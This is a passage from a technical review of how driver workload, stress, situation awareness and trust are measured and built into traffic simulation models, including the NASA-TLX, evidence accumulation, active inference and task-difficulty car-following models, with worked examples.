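Here $x_t$ contains the hidden states at time $t$ (stress and workload), $u_t$ contains outside influences such as the number of nearby road users, and $y_t$ contains measurements such as heart rate, gaze and facial movements. The matrix $A$ determines how far the states persist, $B$ how outside influences change them, and $C$ how the states affect the measurements. $D$ allows outside influences to affect the measurements directly, and $q_t$ and $r_t$ are random errors.

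The model alternates between predicting the states and correcting the prediction. In a simplified example with stress alone, each unit of stress raises the heart rate by 5 beats per minute above a resting rate of 70. If stress was 1 at the last step and 88% of it persists, the model predicts a stress of 0.88 and a heart rate of 74.4. If the sensor then measures 79.4, which is 5 beats above the prediction, the model raises its estimate of stress. With a correction of 0.1 units per beat, the new estimate is 0.88 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.38. The correction per beat is larger when the sensor is more reliable or the prediction less certain.

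With stress and workload as two separate states, the model can combine measurements that respond differently to each. For example, a faster heartbeat with unchanged gaze might point to stress, while a change in gaze might point to workload. The model also estimates whether stress and workload tend to rise and fall together.

Tavakoli and colleagues fitted the model to motorway trips by a small group of drivers (11 in their text, but 12 in their results). For every driver, two separate states fitted the recordings better than one. Stress and workload rose together in some drivers and moved in opposite directions in others.

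Stress and workload both persisted strongly. For one driver, the model carried over 88% of stress and 98% of workload from 10 s earlier. At those rates, and without new influences, half of the stress would remain after about 55 s and half of the workload after nearly 5 minutes. In a traffic simulation with half-second steps, stress would then keep about 99.4% of its value at each step. A modeller who drew a new random value at each step would make the driver's state fluctuate far too quickly. But these rates may be too high, because the researchers smoothed the heart-rate data and calculated gaze patterns over periods of time, which makes neighbouring values more alike.

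A better fit does not prove that the two hidden quantities are stress and workload. For the same driver, workload appeared to fall when more road users were nearby. Tavakoli and colleagues suggest this was because the driver used a phone more in slow traffic. Their gaze measure treated the phone and the car's controls as one area, so a driver absorbed in a phone would seem to have a low workload.

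## Cognitive constructs such as workload, situation awareness and trust

Workload is a cognitive construct, which means that a theory defines it and researchers estimate it from several indicators because no sensor measures it directly. Tavakoli and colleagues inferred drivers' workload from heart rate, gaze and facial movements, which required a theory of how workload affects each of them. A fast heartbeat alone could also indicate stress, but high workload becomes the more likely explanation if the driver also reports working hard and responds late to a second task.

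Situation awareness, trust in automation and mental models are constructs in the same sense. Researchers often use them to explain why people struggle with automated vehicles, but critics doubt that they explain anything.

### Mental workload and how it differs from task demand

Mental workload depends on both the demands of the task and the person doing it. Lifting a box takes the same force for everyone, but how hard the lift is depends on fitness and training. Mental workload is likewise relative and has no physical unit, as de Waard and Lewis-Evans (2014) point out in *Self-report scales alone cannot capture mental workload*.

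Chrysikopoulos defines workload as the proportion of their capacity that a person devotes to a task. Workload can differ from task saturation. For example, if saturation is 0.8 but the driver stops trying to hold a steady headway and devotes only half of their capacity to driving, their workload is 0.5.

Workload also differs from performance, because people can compensate with effort. In a model by de Waard that Chrysikopoulos describes, drivers facing a harder task maintain their performance for a while by trying harder. They also need effort to stay attentive on a very dull road. Workload is therefore lowest at moderate demand, and driving can look normal when demand is higher or lower.

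Mark Young and Neville Stanton add that a driver's capacity may shrink when demand stays low. If it falls from 1 to 0.6 during a quiet stretch, the driver cannot meet a sudden demand of 0.8 that they could have met after a busier stretch.

### Measuring workload with the NASA-TLX

Researchers most often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) questionnaire. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (Hart and Staveland, 1988) draws on ratings of ten workload-related factors from 16 experiments. The finished questionnaire has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration.

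In the original procedure, people also compare the scales in pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. Six scales make 15 pairs, and each scale's weight is the number of times the person chose it. The table shows an invented example for one drive, with ratings from 0 to 100.

| Scale | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 |
| Time pressure | 60 | 4 |
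| Effort | 60 | 3 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |

The weighted score is 870/15 = 58, while the plain average is 45. Researchers still disagree about whether the weights are worth collecting, according to de Winter (2014) in *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX*. The two kinds of score correlate highly across groups of people, but studies that report weighted scores are not directly comparable with studies that report plain averages.

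The performance scale causes a different problem because it runs from good on the left to bad on the right, and some people read it the wrong way round. In the example, that would turn a 30 into a 70 and raise the plain average from 45 to about 52. The developers noticed this confusion in 1986, but the scale has stayed the same.

The questionnaire has remained popular despite these flaws. De Winter's searches of Google Scholar found 49 documents mentioning it from 1985 to 1988 and 2,966 from 2009 to 2012. Babaei and Dingler report more than 19,000 citations. De Winter thinks researchers choose it mainly because other researchers do, since rival questionnaires perform about as well.

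The NASA-TLX also gives only one score for a whole drive, so two frantic minutes may not show among twenty easy ones. The score is based on what people notice about themselves, and Matthews and colleagues suggest that subjective workload may be a matter of self-perception, only loosely related to brain activity or how the person processes the task.

Other measures have different weaknesses. Bodily signals change from moment to moment but also respond to things other than workload. A second task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on, shows how much spare capacity the driver has, but Liang and colleagues warn that it adds to the workload it is meant to measure.

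### Situation awareness

Mica Endsley's widely used 1988 definition divides situation awareness into three levels. Perception means noticing relevant things, such as brake lights several cars ahead. Comprehension means understanding what they imply, for example that a queue is forming. Projection means anticipating what will happen next, such as the car directly ahead braking within a few seconds. A driver who misses the brake lights is unlikely to recognise the queue or anticipate the braking.

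Chrysikopoulos cites the psychologist Christopher Wickens, who distinguishes workload, which is mainly how much mental work someone is doing, from situation awareness, which is how accurately they understand the situation. Both can rise together, because keeping track of traffic takes effort, but a phone call can raise workload while lowering situation awareness, because it uses up attention that the driver needs for the road.

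*Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* (Linkov and Vanžura, 2021) reviews methods of measuring situation awareness. The table summarises the main methods and their weaknesses.

| Method | What researchers do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze probes | pause a simulation, blank the screen and ask about the traffic | knowledge that drivers use unconsciously, and changes between pauses |
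| Questions during the drive | ask about the traffic without pausing | what the driver would have noticed without the question |
| Eye tracking | record where the driver looks | whether the driver understood what they saw |
| Self-rating | ask drivers how aware they were | anything drivers do not know they missed |
| Driving performance | count collisions or harsh braking | good awareness followed by poor control, or bad awareness followed by luck |

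The best-known freeze-probe method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Endsley reviewed studies of whether the pauses disrupt the task, as critics argue, and found no harm to performance. Researchers cannot use the method on a public road because they cannot blank the windscreen there.

How researchers stop the simulation can also affect the results. Jackson and colleagues, whom Linkov and Vanžura cite, found that experienced drivers answered more accurately than inexperienced ones when the screen went black, but not when the last image stayed on the screen. This may be because experienced drivers extract information faster, which doesn't help them when everyone has time to study the picture.

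Endsley found that self-ratings of situation awareness do not correlate with methods such as SAGAT and concluded that they show people's confidence in their awareness. In *Feedback and driver situation awareness (SA)* (2008), recall questions and drivers' spoken commentaries both detected an effect of vehicle feedback on awareness, but self-ratings did not agree with them. Drivers seemed not to realise when their awareness was poor, which is a serious limitation for any study that relies on self-ratings.

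### Trust and mental models

Trust in automation is usually defined as the attitude that a system will help a person achieve their goals, even though the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. Other definitions treat trust as an intention or a willingness to act, as Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues (2016) note in *Psychological constructs in driving automation*. The choice of definition affects how trust is measured. An exhausted driver may let a car steer without trusting it much, and a researcher who measured trust by hands-off time would record high trust.

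Trust scales ask people how far they agree with statements such as "the system is dependable". They miss changes in trust between questionnaires and cannot show whether the trust is justified. A score of 6 out of 7 is reasonable for a car that copes with nearly everything on its route, but dangerous for one that often fails at roadworks. Gaze gives a continuous measure, but a driver who rarely checks the road may trust the car or may be absorbed in a film.

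A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works, which they use to predict what it will do. A driver may believe that cruise control will brake for a stationary car when it will not. To study mental models, researchers can ask drivers to explain the system or to predict what it will do in particular situations. Explanations leave out knowledge that people cannot put into words, and drivers may think about stationary cars for the first time only when they are asked about them.

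Mental models matter for the other constructs too. Linkov and Vanžura cite evidence that drivers' situation awareness depends on receiving a correct description of how the car drives itself. They also cite Endsley's finding that awareness falls as trust in automation rises, because people become less attentive.

### Two maps of the connections

In 2000 Stanton and Young proposed a psychological model of driving with automation. It connects eight factors: situation awareness, mental workload, mental models, trust, stress, task demands, feedback and locus of control. Locus of control, a personal trait, is the extent to which people believe their own actions determine what happens to them. Their diagram of the model does not show whether the connections are causal or correlational, or whether one factor raises or lowers another.

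Heikoop and colleagues tried to supply this information by counting the links between factors that other researchers had described. They combined these eight factors with seven more, including attention and fatigue, and searched Google Scholar for every pair. After filtering, they had 43 articles that mentioned at least one link. They kept the nine factors that appeared most often in links with a stated direction and sign.

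In the resulting model, task demands affect workload, workload affects attention, and attention affects situation awareness. Both very low and very high workload cause stress, and low task demands increase fatigue. A driver's mental model can change their trust over time. The model connects cognitive constructs to driver states, but it leaves out locus of control, the clearest trait considered, because it appeared in too few links.

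The most common claim was that workload increases attention, which 13 articles supported and one contradicted. These are counts of statements, including citations of earlier work, so several articles could be repeating the same finding. Heikoop and colleagues acknowledge that consensus does not imply truth and that researchers may favour constructs that are popular or easy to measure.

Heikoop and colleagues also overrode some of the counts. They left a direct effect of task demands on attention out of the model, although seven articles described one, because they reasoned that the tasks in most of those articles involved mental workload, which then affected attention. This is plausible, but it is a theoretical judgement, and it makes the model less purely descriptive than they intended.

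A single arrow between two constructs can mislead, as studies of automation and situation awareness show. Some studies in Linkov and Vanžura's review found that more automation reduced situation awareness, while others found that adaptive cruise control improved it. Bashiri and Mann's explanation is that automation reduces awareness only when it takes over activities that need conscious attention. Experienced drivers steer with little thought, so automating the steering reduces their awareness only slightly.

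### Testing the connections with 324 questionnaires

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2020) estimated the strength of such connections in *Structural Equation Modeling of Drivers' Situation Awareness Considering Road and Driver Factors*. They analysed questionnaires from 324 people who had driven in the previous three days, using a structural equation model that treats each construct as a hidden quantity behind a group of answers and estimates how these quantities affect one another. The table shows the results in standard deviations. For example, drivers one standard deviation higher in cognitive ability would have situation awareness half a standard deviation higher, other things being equal.

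| Factor | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities | 0.500 | none | 0.500 |
| Driver state (emotion and fatigue) | 0.171 | 0.189 | 0.360 |
| Age | 0.121 | 0.156 | 0.277 |
| Driving experience | 0.120 | 0.078 | 0.198 |
| Gender (male) | 0.113 | 0.043 | 0.156 |
| Road characteristics | −0.181 | −0.033 | −0.213 |
| Distraction | −0.136 | −0.117 | −0.253 |

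Each indirect effect is the product of the coefficients along its route. A better driver state raises cognitive ability by 0.290, which contributes 0.290 × 0.500 = 0.145 to awareness. A better driver state also reduces distraction, which adds 0.024 directly and 0.020 through cognitive ability. These indirect effects total 0.189, more than half of the estimated effect of driver state.

The study combines demographics, states and constructs in one model, but its numbers deserve little weight because drivers rated both their own awareness and their own abilities. Given Endsley's finding about self-ratings, the model may describe drivers' confidence, and confident drivers probably rate themselves highly on both.

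The result for driver state is also hard to reconcile with the raw data. Emotion and fatigue, the two measures of driver state, correlated slightly negatively with awareness (−0.09 and −0.08), yet the effect of driver state in the model is positive (0.360).

The model fitted poorly at first, so Yang and colleagues added links to improve it. Two measures of fit were still below the recommended minimum of 0.90, at 0.874 and 0.848. Only six of the 324 people were over 50, so the effect of age is mostly a difference between young and middle-aged drivers.

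### Whether the constructs are folk models

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued in *Human factors and folk models* that researchers often use everyday explanations as if they were scientific ones. Their main example is complacency caused by automation. Investigators might blame complacency when a pilot fails to notice that the autopilot has gone wrong. If their only evidence is that the pilot failed to notice, they have renamed the failure without explaining it.

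Dekker and Hollnagel also argued that nothing could prove such explanations wrong, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for. They recommended studying characteristics of performance instead of uncertain states of mind. In the pilot's case, investigators could examine how often the pilot checked each instrument and how often each one needed checking.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens defended situation awareness, workload and trust in a 2008 reply. They cited many experiments that use behaviour, bodily signals and ratings to measure these constructs separately from performance. As de Winter recounts, they also argued that a construct such as workload "is not a statement of fact", so asking whether it is falsifiable makes no sense.

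The criticism that constructs merely relabel behaviour does not apply when researchers measure a construct separately from the behaviour they want to explain. De Winter illustrates this with a scheme by the psychologist Peter Hancock. A person whose workload rises while performance stays the same is probably compensating with effort, while a person whose workload falls as performance gets worse may have given up. Workload ratings could therefore reveal a difference between two dashboards that lead to equally good driving, since higher ratings for one would be a sign that its drivers have less capacity in reserve.

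The criticism is still fair when investigators blame a crash on poor situation awareness and their only evidence of it is the crash itself. Explanations based on Fuller's concept of capability can have the same flaw.

Parasuraman and colleagues are right that a definition cannot be true or false, but claims that use the definition can be, and some of these are too vague to falsify. Heikoop and colleagues found that feedback increased attention in some articles and reduced it in others. They suggested that the effect depends on whether the feedback is proper or improper. Unless researchers specify in advance what counts as proper feedback, this explanation fits any result. A claim that stress is high at both low and high workload has the same problem if nobody specifies where "low" ends.

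The objection to overgeneralising is also still valid, because much of the research on situation awareness comes from aviation. Heikoop and colleagues warn that trained pilots following set procedures differ greatly from ordinary drivers.

De Winter proposes a compromise that distinguishes two kinds of measurement. Some measurements, such as length, represent a property that exists independently of the ruler. Others, such as a quality-of-life score, are useful because they predict something, even if no single underlying property corresponds to the score. De Winter places workload and situation awareness close to the second kind.

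Successful prediction is a reasonable standard. But if the measuring procedure defines workload, then two questionnaires define two different workloads, and researchers have no grounds for asking which one measures workload better. De Waard and Lewis-Evans object to relying on self-reports alone. Their objection makes sense only if workload is more than a questionnaire score.

The critics have since broadened their argument. In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) object to treating people as components of work systems at all. Better questionnaires would not resolve this objection, and traffic simulations could not easily resolve it either, because they have to represent the driver as one part of a larger system.

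### Too many names for too few things

Construct proliferation occurs when researchers treat highly correlated variables as separate constructs, although the variables are really the same. Heikoop and colleagues found the problem most often with mental workload, which also appeared as driver workload, cognitive load, overload and underload. In one article, "workload" meant task demands, and in another, "satisfaction" and "acceptance" were used interchangeably.

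Merging terms can cause the opposite error, grouping different things under one construct. Heikoop and colleagues counted working memory, decision making and listening to the radio as varieties of mental workload. But working memory is an ability, and listening to the radio is a task, which would count as demand in a simulation.

They recommend a test that measures at least two constructs, each with at least two methods. Suppose researchers measure workload and stress, each with a questionnaire and with bodily signals. If the two measures of workload correlate at 0.6, and the workload and stress questionnaires at only 0.2, the constructs are probably distinct. If the correlations are reversed, the scores depend more on the method than on the construct. Yang and colleagues could not run this test because they used only a questionnaire.

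Liang and colleagues also want researchers to establish which constructs depend on which, for example whether workload affects comfort and comfort affects trust. That would help simulation builders avoid counting one influence twice, which matters more as modellers turn constructs such as situation awareness into simulation variables.

### Evidence accumulation

An alternative to these broad constructs is to compute the mental process that produces a response. In evidence-accumulation models, a driver gathers noisy evidence that action is needed and responds when the total reaches a threshold.

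For braking, much of the evidence comes from the growing image of the vehicle ahead, which researchers call looming. Drivers judge distances and speeds poorly, but research that Chrysikopoulos summarises shows that they can estimate the time to a collision from this growth. The image's visual angle is roughly the vehicle's width divided by the gap $s$. Its relative growth rate is therefore $\Delta v/s$, where $\Delta v$ is the approach speed. A simple model is

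$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \frac{\Delta v}{s} + B + \varepsilon$$

Here $E$ is the accumulated evidence, $B$ is the evidence per second from the leader's brake lights, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The driver brakes when $E$ reaches a threshold.

Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed when the leader starts to brake. The table uses illustrative values, with a threshold of 0.1 and brake lights that contribute 0.05 per second. It leaves out noise and the time needed to move the foot.

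| Initial gap and leader's braking | Response using brake lights | Response using looming alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m, 3 m/s² | 1.23 s | 1.95 s | 0.72 s |
| 60 m, 6 m/s² | 0.99 s | 1.38 s | 0.39 s |
| 20 m, 3 m/s² | 0.86 s | 1.13 s | 0.27 s |

The same driver responds faster in more urgent situations, so the model does not need a fixed reaction time. Adding noise to the model also produces a spread of response times.

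Results from manual driving support this dependence on urgency. Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, analysed recordings of real rear-end crashes and near-crashes. Drivers typically started braking less than a second after looming reached a certain level, and sooner when the situation was more urgent. This fits accumulation, although a simple looming threshold could also explain much of it.

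The model can also replace the general claim that workload slows reactions with a more specific one. In *Simulating the effect of cognitive load on braking responses in lead vehicle braking scenarios* (2018), Engström, Markkula and colleagues modelled a mental task that weakens learned responses to signals such as brake lights but leaves the automatic response to looming intact. The delay therefore depends on the situation. In the table, ignoring the brake lights delays the response by 0.72 s at a gap of 60 m but only 0.27 s at 20 m, so an experiment at one gap would give a misleading estimate for the other. Researchers have also applied accumulation models to takeovers.

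### Predictive processing and active inference

Accumulation explains when a driver responds to evidence, but not why the driver was looking at the road. Predictive processing assumes that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and revises its beliefs when the predictions are wrong. A driver approaching a red light expects the car ahead to slow down, so its growing image is not surprising. On an open motorway, the same growing image produces a large prediction error, and the driver needs to respond.

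Active inference extends this idea to action. The simulated driver chooses the action $a$ with the lowest expected free energy, which in simplified form is

$$G(a) = -V(a) - I(a)$$

where $V$ is how well the expected outcome matches the driver's preferences, and $I$ is how much uncertainty the action should remove. Drivers therefore have two reasons to act: to get what they want and to find out what is happening.

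Suppose a driver is reading a phone and believes there is a probability $p$ that the leader has started to brake. If one look at the road would settle the matter, it removes uncertainty of

$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At $p$ = 1%, this is 0.06, and at 10% it is 0.33. If reading has a value of 0.2 and looking at the road has no value beyond the information it provides, the driver keeps reading at 1% but looks up once $p$ reaches about 5%. If $p$ rises by 2.5 percentage points for each second of reading, the driver looks up after 2 s.

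This approach represents situation awareness as the driver's current beliefs and predictions, and a mental model as the rules that generate those predictions. It could represent trust as the probability that the driver assigns to the automation working properly. Each of these has a value at every moment, so a modeller can calculate its effect on behaviour.

Engström, Wei and colleagues (2024) applied active inference to manual driving in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*. They simulated a driver passing an object that blocked the view and a driver dividing glances between the road and a second task. Active inference produced human-like caution in both cases. Reproducing this familiar pattern is an easier test than predicting when particular drivers will slow down or look up.

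The criticism of relabelling does not apply to these models, because they break awareness and workload down into specific steps. But researchers cannot observe the models' thresholds, beliefs and preferences directly either, and must infer them. In the phone example, a driver who looks up after 4 s instead of 2 s may value reading more (0.33 instead of 0.2) or may think the risk grows only half as fast. Gaze recordings alone would look the same in both cases, but a warning about traffic ahead might help only the driver who underestimates the risk.

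## From demand and capacity to driving behaviour in equations

Models of evidence accumulation and active inference simulate a driver's mental process in detail, whereas researchers who simulate whole roads usually add only a few terms to a car-following rule. Some terms impose a delay or an error whose size the modeller chooses. Others calculate how demanding the drive is at each moment and use the result to adjust what the driver perceives and does.

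### Adding delay, error and anticipation

The Human Driver Model comes from Treiber, Kesting and Helbing (2006), in *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models*. It makes four changes to an existing rule such as the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM):

- The driver reacts after a delay.
- The driver misjudges the gap and the speed difference.
- The driver allows for the delay by estimating how the situation has changed in the meantime (temporal anticipation).
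- The driver responds to several vehicles ahead instead of only the nearest (spatial anticipation).

*Network traffic instability in a two-ring system with automated driving* (2019) uses the model to represent human drivers. Their reaction times vary around a mean of 1.2 s. They misjudge gaps and speed differences, but they know their own speed almost exactly because the car displays it.

Temporal anticipation usually assumes that speeds or accelerations stay constant. Suppose a driver at 20 m/s has a reaction time of 1 s and is following a leader at 15 m/s. The driver knows only that the gap was 60 m a second ago and was closing at 5 m/s, so the driver estimates that it is now 55 m. This is correct if neither car has changed speed. If the leader has braked at 3 m/s² throughout that second, the gap is 53.5 m and is closing at 8 m/s.

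Modelled errors of judgement also need to persist over time. A driver who overestimates a gap now will probably still overestimate it half a second later, so Treiber, Kesting and Helbing let the errors change gradually instead of drawing new ones at every time step.

According to van Lint and Calvert, car-following rules mostly produce stable traffic only when reaction times are short, but both kinds of anticipation help to restore stability. Some modellers leave out both reaction time and anticipation. *Jam-avoiding adaptive cruise control (ACC) and its impact on traffic dynamics* describes the Human Driver Model, but for simplicity it simulates human drivers and adaptive cruise control with the same basic rule and different parameters.

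*Modeling the Imperfect Driver* (2018) enhances the Human Driver Model by making reaction times depend on the situation and adding several types of distraction and driving error. In a comparison of both versions with data from a large field test, the enhanced one represented human driving more thoroughly.

### Task difficulty as a ratio of two headways

Saifuzzaman, Zheng and colleagues (2015), in *Revisiting the Task–Capability Interface model for incorporating human factors into car-following models*, turned Fuller's comparison of demand with capability into a single number, task difficulty:

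$$TD = \left(\frac{v\,T}{(1-\delta)\,s}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $v$ is the driver's speed, $s$ the gap to the leader and $T$ the desired headway. The risk parameter $\delta$ represents the extra risk the driver perceives because of an impairment such as distraction, and $\gamma$ sets how sensitive the driver is to difficulty. The driver perceives speed and gap after a reaction time, which an impairment can lengthen by $\varphi$ seconds.

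The formula divides demand by capability. Demand rises with speed and falls as the gap grows, so it is $v/s$. Saifuzzaman and colleagues assume that more capable drivers want shorter headways, so dividing by capability becomes multiplying by the desired headway, $T$. Since $s/v$ is the driver's current headway, $vT/s$ is the desired headway divided by the current one. The driver in the opening example is travelling at 20 m/s, 60 m behind a leader at the same speed. That driver wants a headway of 1.2 s and has 3 s, so with $\delta$ = 0 and $\gamma$ = 1, task difficulty is 0.4.

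With a positive $\delta$, the driver recognises the impairment and finds the task harder. With $\delta = 0.5$, difficulty in the example doubles to 0.8. A driver with $\delta = 0$ perceives no extra risk, and one with a negative value, perhaps after drinking, drives more aggressively than usual. As $\delta$ approaches 1, difficulty grows without limit, which represents a driver who feels that only stopping will avoid a crash.

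Van Lint and Calvert reprint this formula with the speed difference $\Delta v$ in place of the speed $v$. Saifuzzaman's doctoral thesis, *Incorporating risk taking and driver errors in car-following models* (2016), reproduces the 2015 paper and confirms that the original uses $v$. With $\Delta v$, a driver who matched the leader's speed would have no task difficulty, even one metre behind the leader.

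The formula's weakest assumption is that desired headway represents capability. This fits the finding that experienced drivers tend to keep shorter headways than novices, but a driver may also follow closely because of impatience or overconfidence. In Saifuzzaman's simulator experiment, drivers with provisional licences kept headways 0.81 s longer than fully licensed drivers, other things being equal, which fits the assumption. But women kept headways 0.68 s shorter than men, and few people would conclude that the women were more capable drivers.

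### How task difficulty changes the IDM and Gipps's model

In the IDM, Saifuzzaman and colleagues multiply the desired gap $s^*$ by task difficulty:

$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta_0}-\left(\frac{s^*\,TD}{s}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The exponent $\delta_0$ is the standard IDM exponent, set to 4 in these examples, and is unrelated to the risk parameter. With van Lint and Calvert's values, the original IDM gives an acceleration of 1.83 m/s² in the opening example. With a task difficulty of 0.4, this rises to 2.54 m/s², because the driver finds the situation easy and is willing to follow more closely. If a phone call gives the driver a $\delta$ of 0.72, difficulty rises to 1.43 and acceleration falls to 0.94 m/s².

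Gipps's model uses the lower of two speeds, an open-road speed and a safe stopping speed. Task difficulty divides the acceleration used for the open-road speed. It also changes the safe speed:

$$v_{\text{safe}} = b\,\tau\,TD + \sqrt{b^2\tau^2 - b\left[2(s-s_0) - v\tau - \frac{v_L^2}{\hat b}\right]}$$

Here $b$ is the driver's desired braking (a negative number), $\tau$ the reaction time, including any delay from impairment, $s_0$ the standstill distance, $v_L$ the leader's speed and $\hat b$ the driver's estimate of how hard the leader will brake. Because $b\tau$ is negative, higher task difficulty lowers the safe speed.

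Saifuzzaman illustrates this with two cars travelling at 20 km/h, 10 m apart, when the leader suddenly brakes at 4.5 m/s². The follower has a reaction time of 2 s and a desired headway of 1 s. Distraction adds 0.3 s to the reaction time.

| Follower | Task difficulty | Speed after reacting | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gipps's original model | not used | 12.6 km/h | 3.0 m |
| Not distracted | 0.6 | 19.1 km/h | 1.3 m |
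| Distracted and aware of the risk ($\delta$ = 0.6) | 1.4 | 4.7 km/h | 3.0 m |
| Distracted and unaware of the risk ($\delta$ = 0) | 0.6 | 18.4 km/h | −1.4 m, a collision |

The model can therefore produce a crash when a driver reacts more slowly but does not compensate. A weakness of the model is that its formula for task difficulty includes speed and gap but not the leader's braking. The calculated difficulty is therefore low just as the situation becomes an emergency, and even the undistracted driver in the example hardly slows down.

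### What the simulator calibration found

To calibrate the models, Saifuzzaman and colleagues used a driving simulator in which 32 people aged 18 to 26 followed a car along 245 m of a city street. Each person drove once without a phone, once while talking on a handheld phone and once while talking hands-free, but the calibration did not use the hands-free drives. After excluding three people who changed lanes, they used 20 drivers for calibration and nine for validation. They fitted the ordinary parameters to the drives without a phone, then kept those fixed and fitted only $\delta$ and $\varphi$ to the drives with a handheld phone.

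The fitted values varied widely. Driver 12 increased the average spacing from 25.1 m to 38.8 m during the phone call and slowed from 35.8 to 31.0 km/h, which gave a $\delta$ of 0.72. Driver 6 kept almost the same spacing and had a $\delta$ of 0. A few drivers had negative values, including one at −10, the lowest the calibration allowed. In the modified Gipps model, the mean added reaction time was 0.19 s, but seven of the 20 drivers showed no increase.

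On the nine validation drivers, the average error in spacing during phone calls was 33.1% for the original Gipps model and 11.5% for the modified one. The original model used parameters from undistracted driving, so it could not represent the effect of the call. When the researchers refitted it to the drives with a phone, its error fell to 14.3%. Most of the modified model's apparent advantage therefore came from using data on distracted driving, although it needed only two new values to do so.

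A good fit also does not show that $\delta$ measures perceived risk, because the researchers inferred $\delta$ from the larger gap and then used it to explain that gap. Saifuzzaman acknowledges that drivers may have slowed down to compensate for the risk or as a by-product of distraction. Asking the drivers to rate the risk and comparing their ratings with $\delta$ would help separate these explanations.

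### Separating the ideal driver from the human one

Van Lint and Calvert's framework has two layers. The upper layer is an idealised driving rule, in their case the IDM+. The lower layer calculates task demand and awareness and uses them to change the information and parameters that go into the rule. A modeller can therefore replace the driving rule or test a new psychological mechanism without changing the other layer.

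The lower layer starts with a curve for each task that shows how much information processing the task requires. Van Lint and Calvert call these curves "fundamental diagrams of task demand", after the diagrams that traffic engineers use to relate speed to density. Both kinds of diagram describe a relationship without explaining its cause. Van Lint and Calvert express demand as a fraction of a standard driver's capacity, which they set at 1.

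For car following, demand depends on the current headway $h$. It is 1 at or below a minimum headway $h_{\min}$ and 0.5 at 3 s or more. In between, it should fall in a straight line:

$$TD_{\text{follow}} = 1 - 0.5\,\frac{h-h_{\min}}{3-h_{\min}}$$

If $h_{\min}$ were 1 s, demand would therefore be 0.75 at a headway of 2 s. The published equation mistakenly makes demand rise with headway between the two limits, contrary to the text. Van Lint and Calvert also intend hard braking to increase demand by raising $h_{\min}$, but the equation for $h_{\min}$ has a sign error too, so hard braking lowers it.

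The distraction in Van Lint and Calvert's simulations is an accident on the opposite carriageway, which drivers turn to look at. Its demand on their attention rises steadily from zero 400 m before the site to 0.8 at the site, stays at that level for 200 m, and falls to zero over the next 200 m. Van Lint and Calvert suggest that 0.8 could represent a driver who looks at the accident about four fifths of the time. At 20 m/s, the distraction lasts 40 s.

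The framework calculates task saturation by dividing the sum of the demands by the driver's capacity. Van Lint and Calvert describe the addition as a hypothesis that needs testing. There are plausible exceptions, such as a conversation that keeps a tired driver awake.

### A worked case of distraction

The driver in the opening example has a headway of 3 s, so the demand from following is 0.5. Passing the accident adds 0.8, so with a capacity of 1, saturation is 1.3. Dropping further back would not lower saturation, because the demand from following never falls below 0.5 in this model. Moving closer would raise saturation, up to 1.8 at the minimum headway.

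Awareness is complete (1) while saturation is below 0.8, and falls to its minimum of 0.5 at a saturation of 2. In the example it is

$$SA = 1 - 0.5 \times \frac{1.3-0.8}{2-0.8} \approx 0.79$$

The loss of awareness, $\varepsilon$ = 1 − $SA$ ≈ 0.21, makes the driver misjudge gaps and speed differences by 21% and adds 2$\varepsilon$ ≈ 0.42 s to any ordinary reaction time. Each simulated driver either always overestimates both gaps and speed differences or always underestimates both.

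The same distraction makes drivers bolder if they overestimate gaps and more cautious if they underestimate them. A driver who overestimates perceives a 60 m gap as 72.5 m. The desired gap is still 32 m, so the IDM+ gives an acceleration of 3 × [1 − (32/72.5)²] ≈ 2.42 m/s², compared with 2.15 m/s² without distraction. A driver who underestimates perceives the same gap as 47.5 m and accelerates at only 1.64 m/s².

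The speed difference in this example is zero, so misjudging it by 21% has no effect, and the lag has none until something changes. If the leader brakes at 3 m/s², the gap is closing at 1.25 m/s after the added 0.42 s, not counting ordinary reaction time.

Capacity also changes the result. The table repeats the calculation for the lowest, standard and highest capacities in van Lint and Calvert's simulations.

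| Task capacity | Saturation | Awareness | Error in gap | Added lag | Acceleration if overestimating | Acceleration if underestimating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.63 | 0.66 | 34% | 0.69 s | 2.53 m/s² | 1.02 m/s² |
| 1.0 | 1.30 | 0.79 | 21% | 0.42 s | 2.42 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² |
| 1.2 | 1.08 | 0.88 | 12% | 0.24 s | 2.32 m/s² | 1.90 m/s² |

Without the distraction, all three drivers behave identically because their saturation is below 0.8. A single fixed value for capacity thus produces differences between drivers only when the drive becomes demanding.

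Van Lint and Calvert assumed the shapes and values of the curves, which they call arbitrary, and say they have no empirical evidence that overload makes drivers' perceptual biases worse. They adopt Endsley's three levels of awareness, but their simulations reduce only comprehension, so the simulated driver never overlooks the car ahead entirely.

### Which way the driver adapts

Overloaded drivers can also change what they want. In the simulations this starts at the same saturation of 0.8, and the strength of the adaptation, $\varepsilon_{TS}$, is the amount by which saturation exceeds 0.8, up to a limit of 1. In the form that van Lint and Calvert evidently intended, the new desired speed and headway are

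$$v_0' = (1-\beta_v\,\varepsilon_{TS})\,v_0 \qquad T' = (1+\beta_T\,\varepsilon_{TS})\,T$$

where $\beta_v$ and $\beta_T$ determine how strongly the driver adapts.

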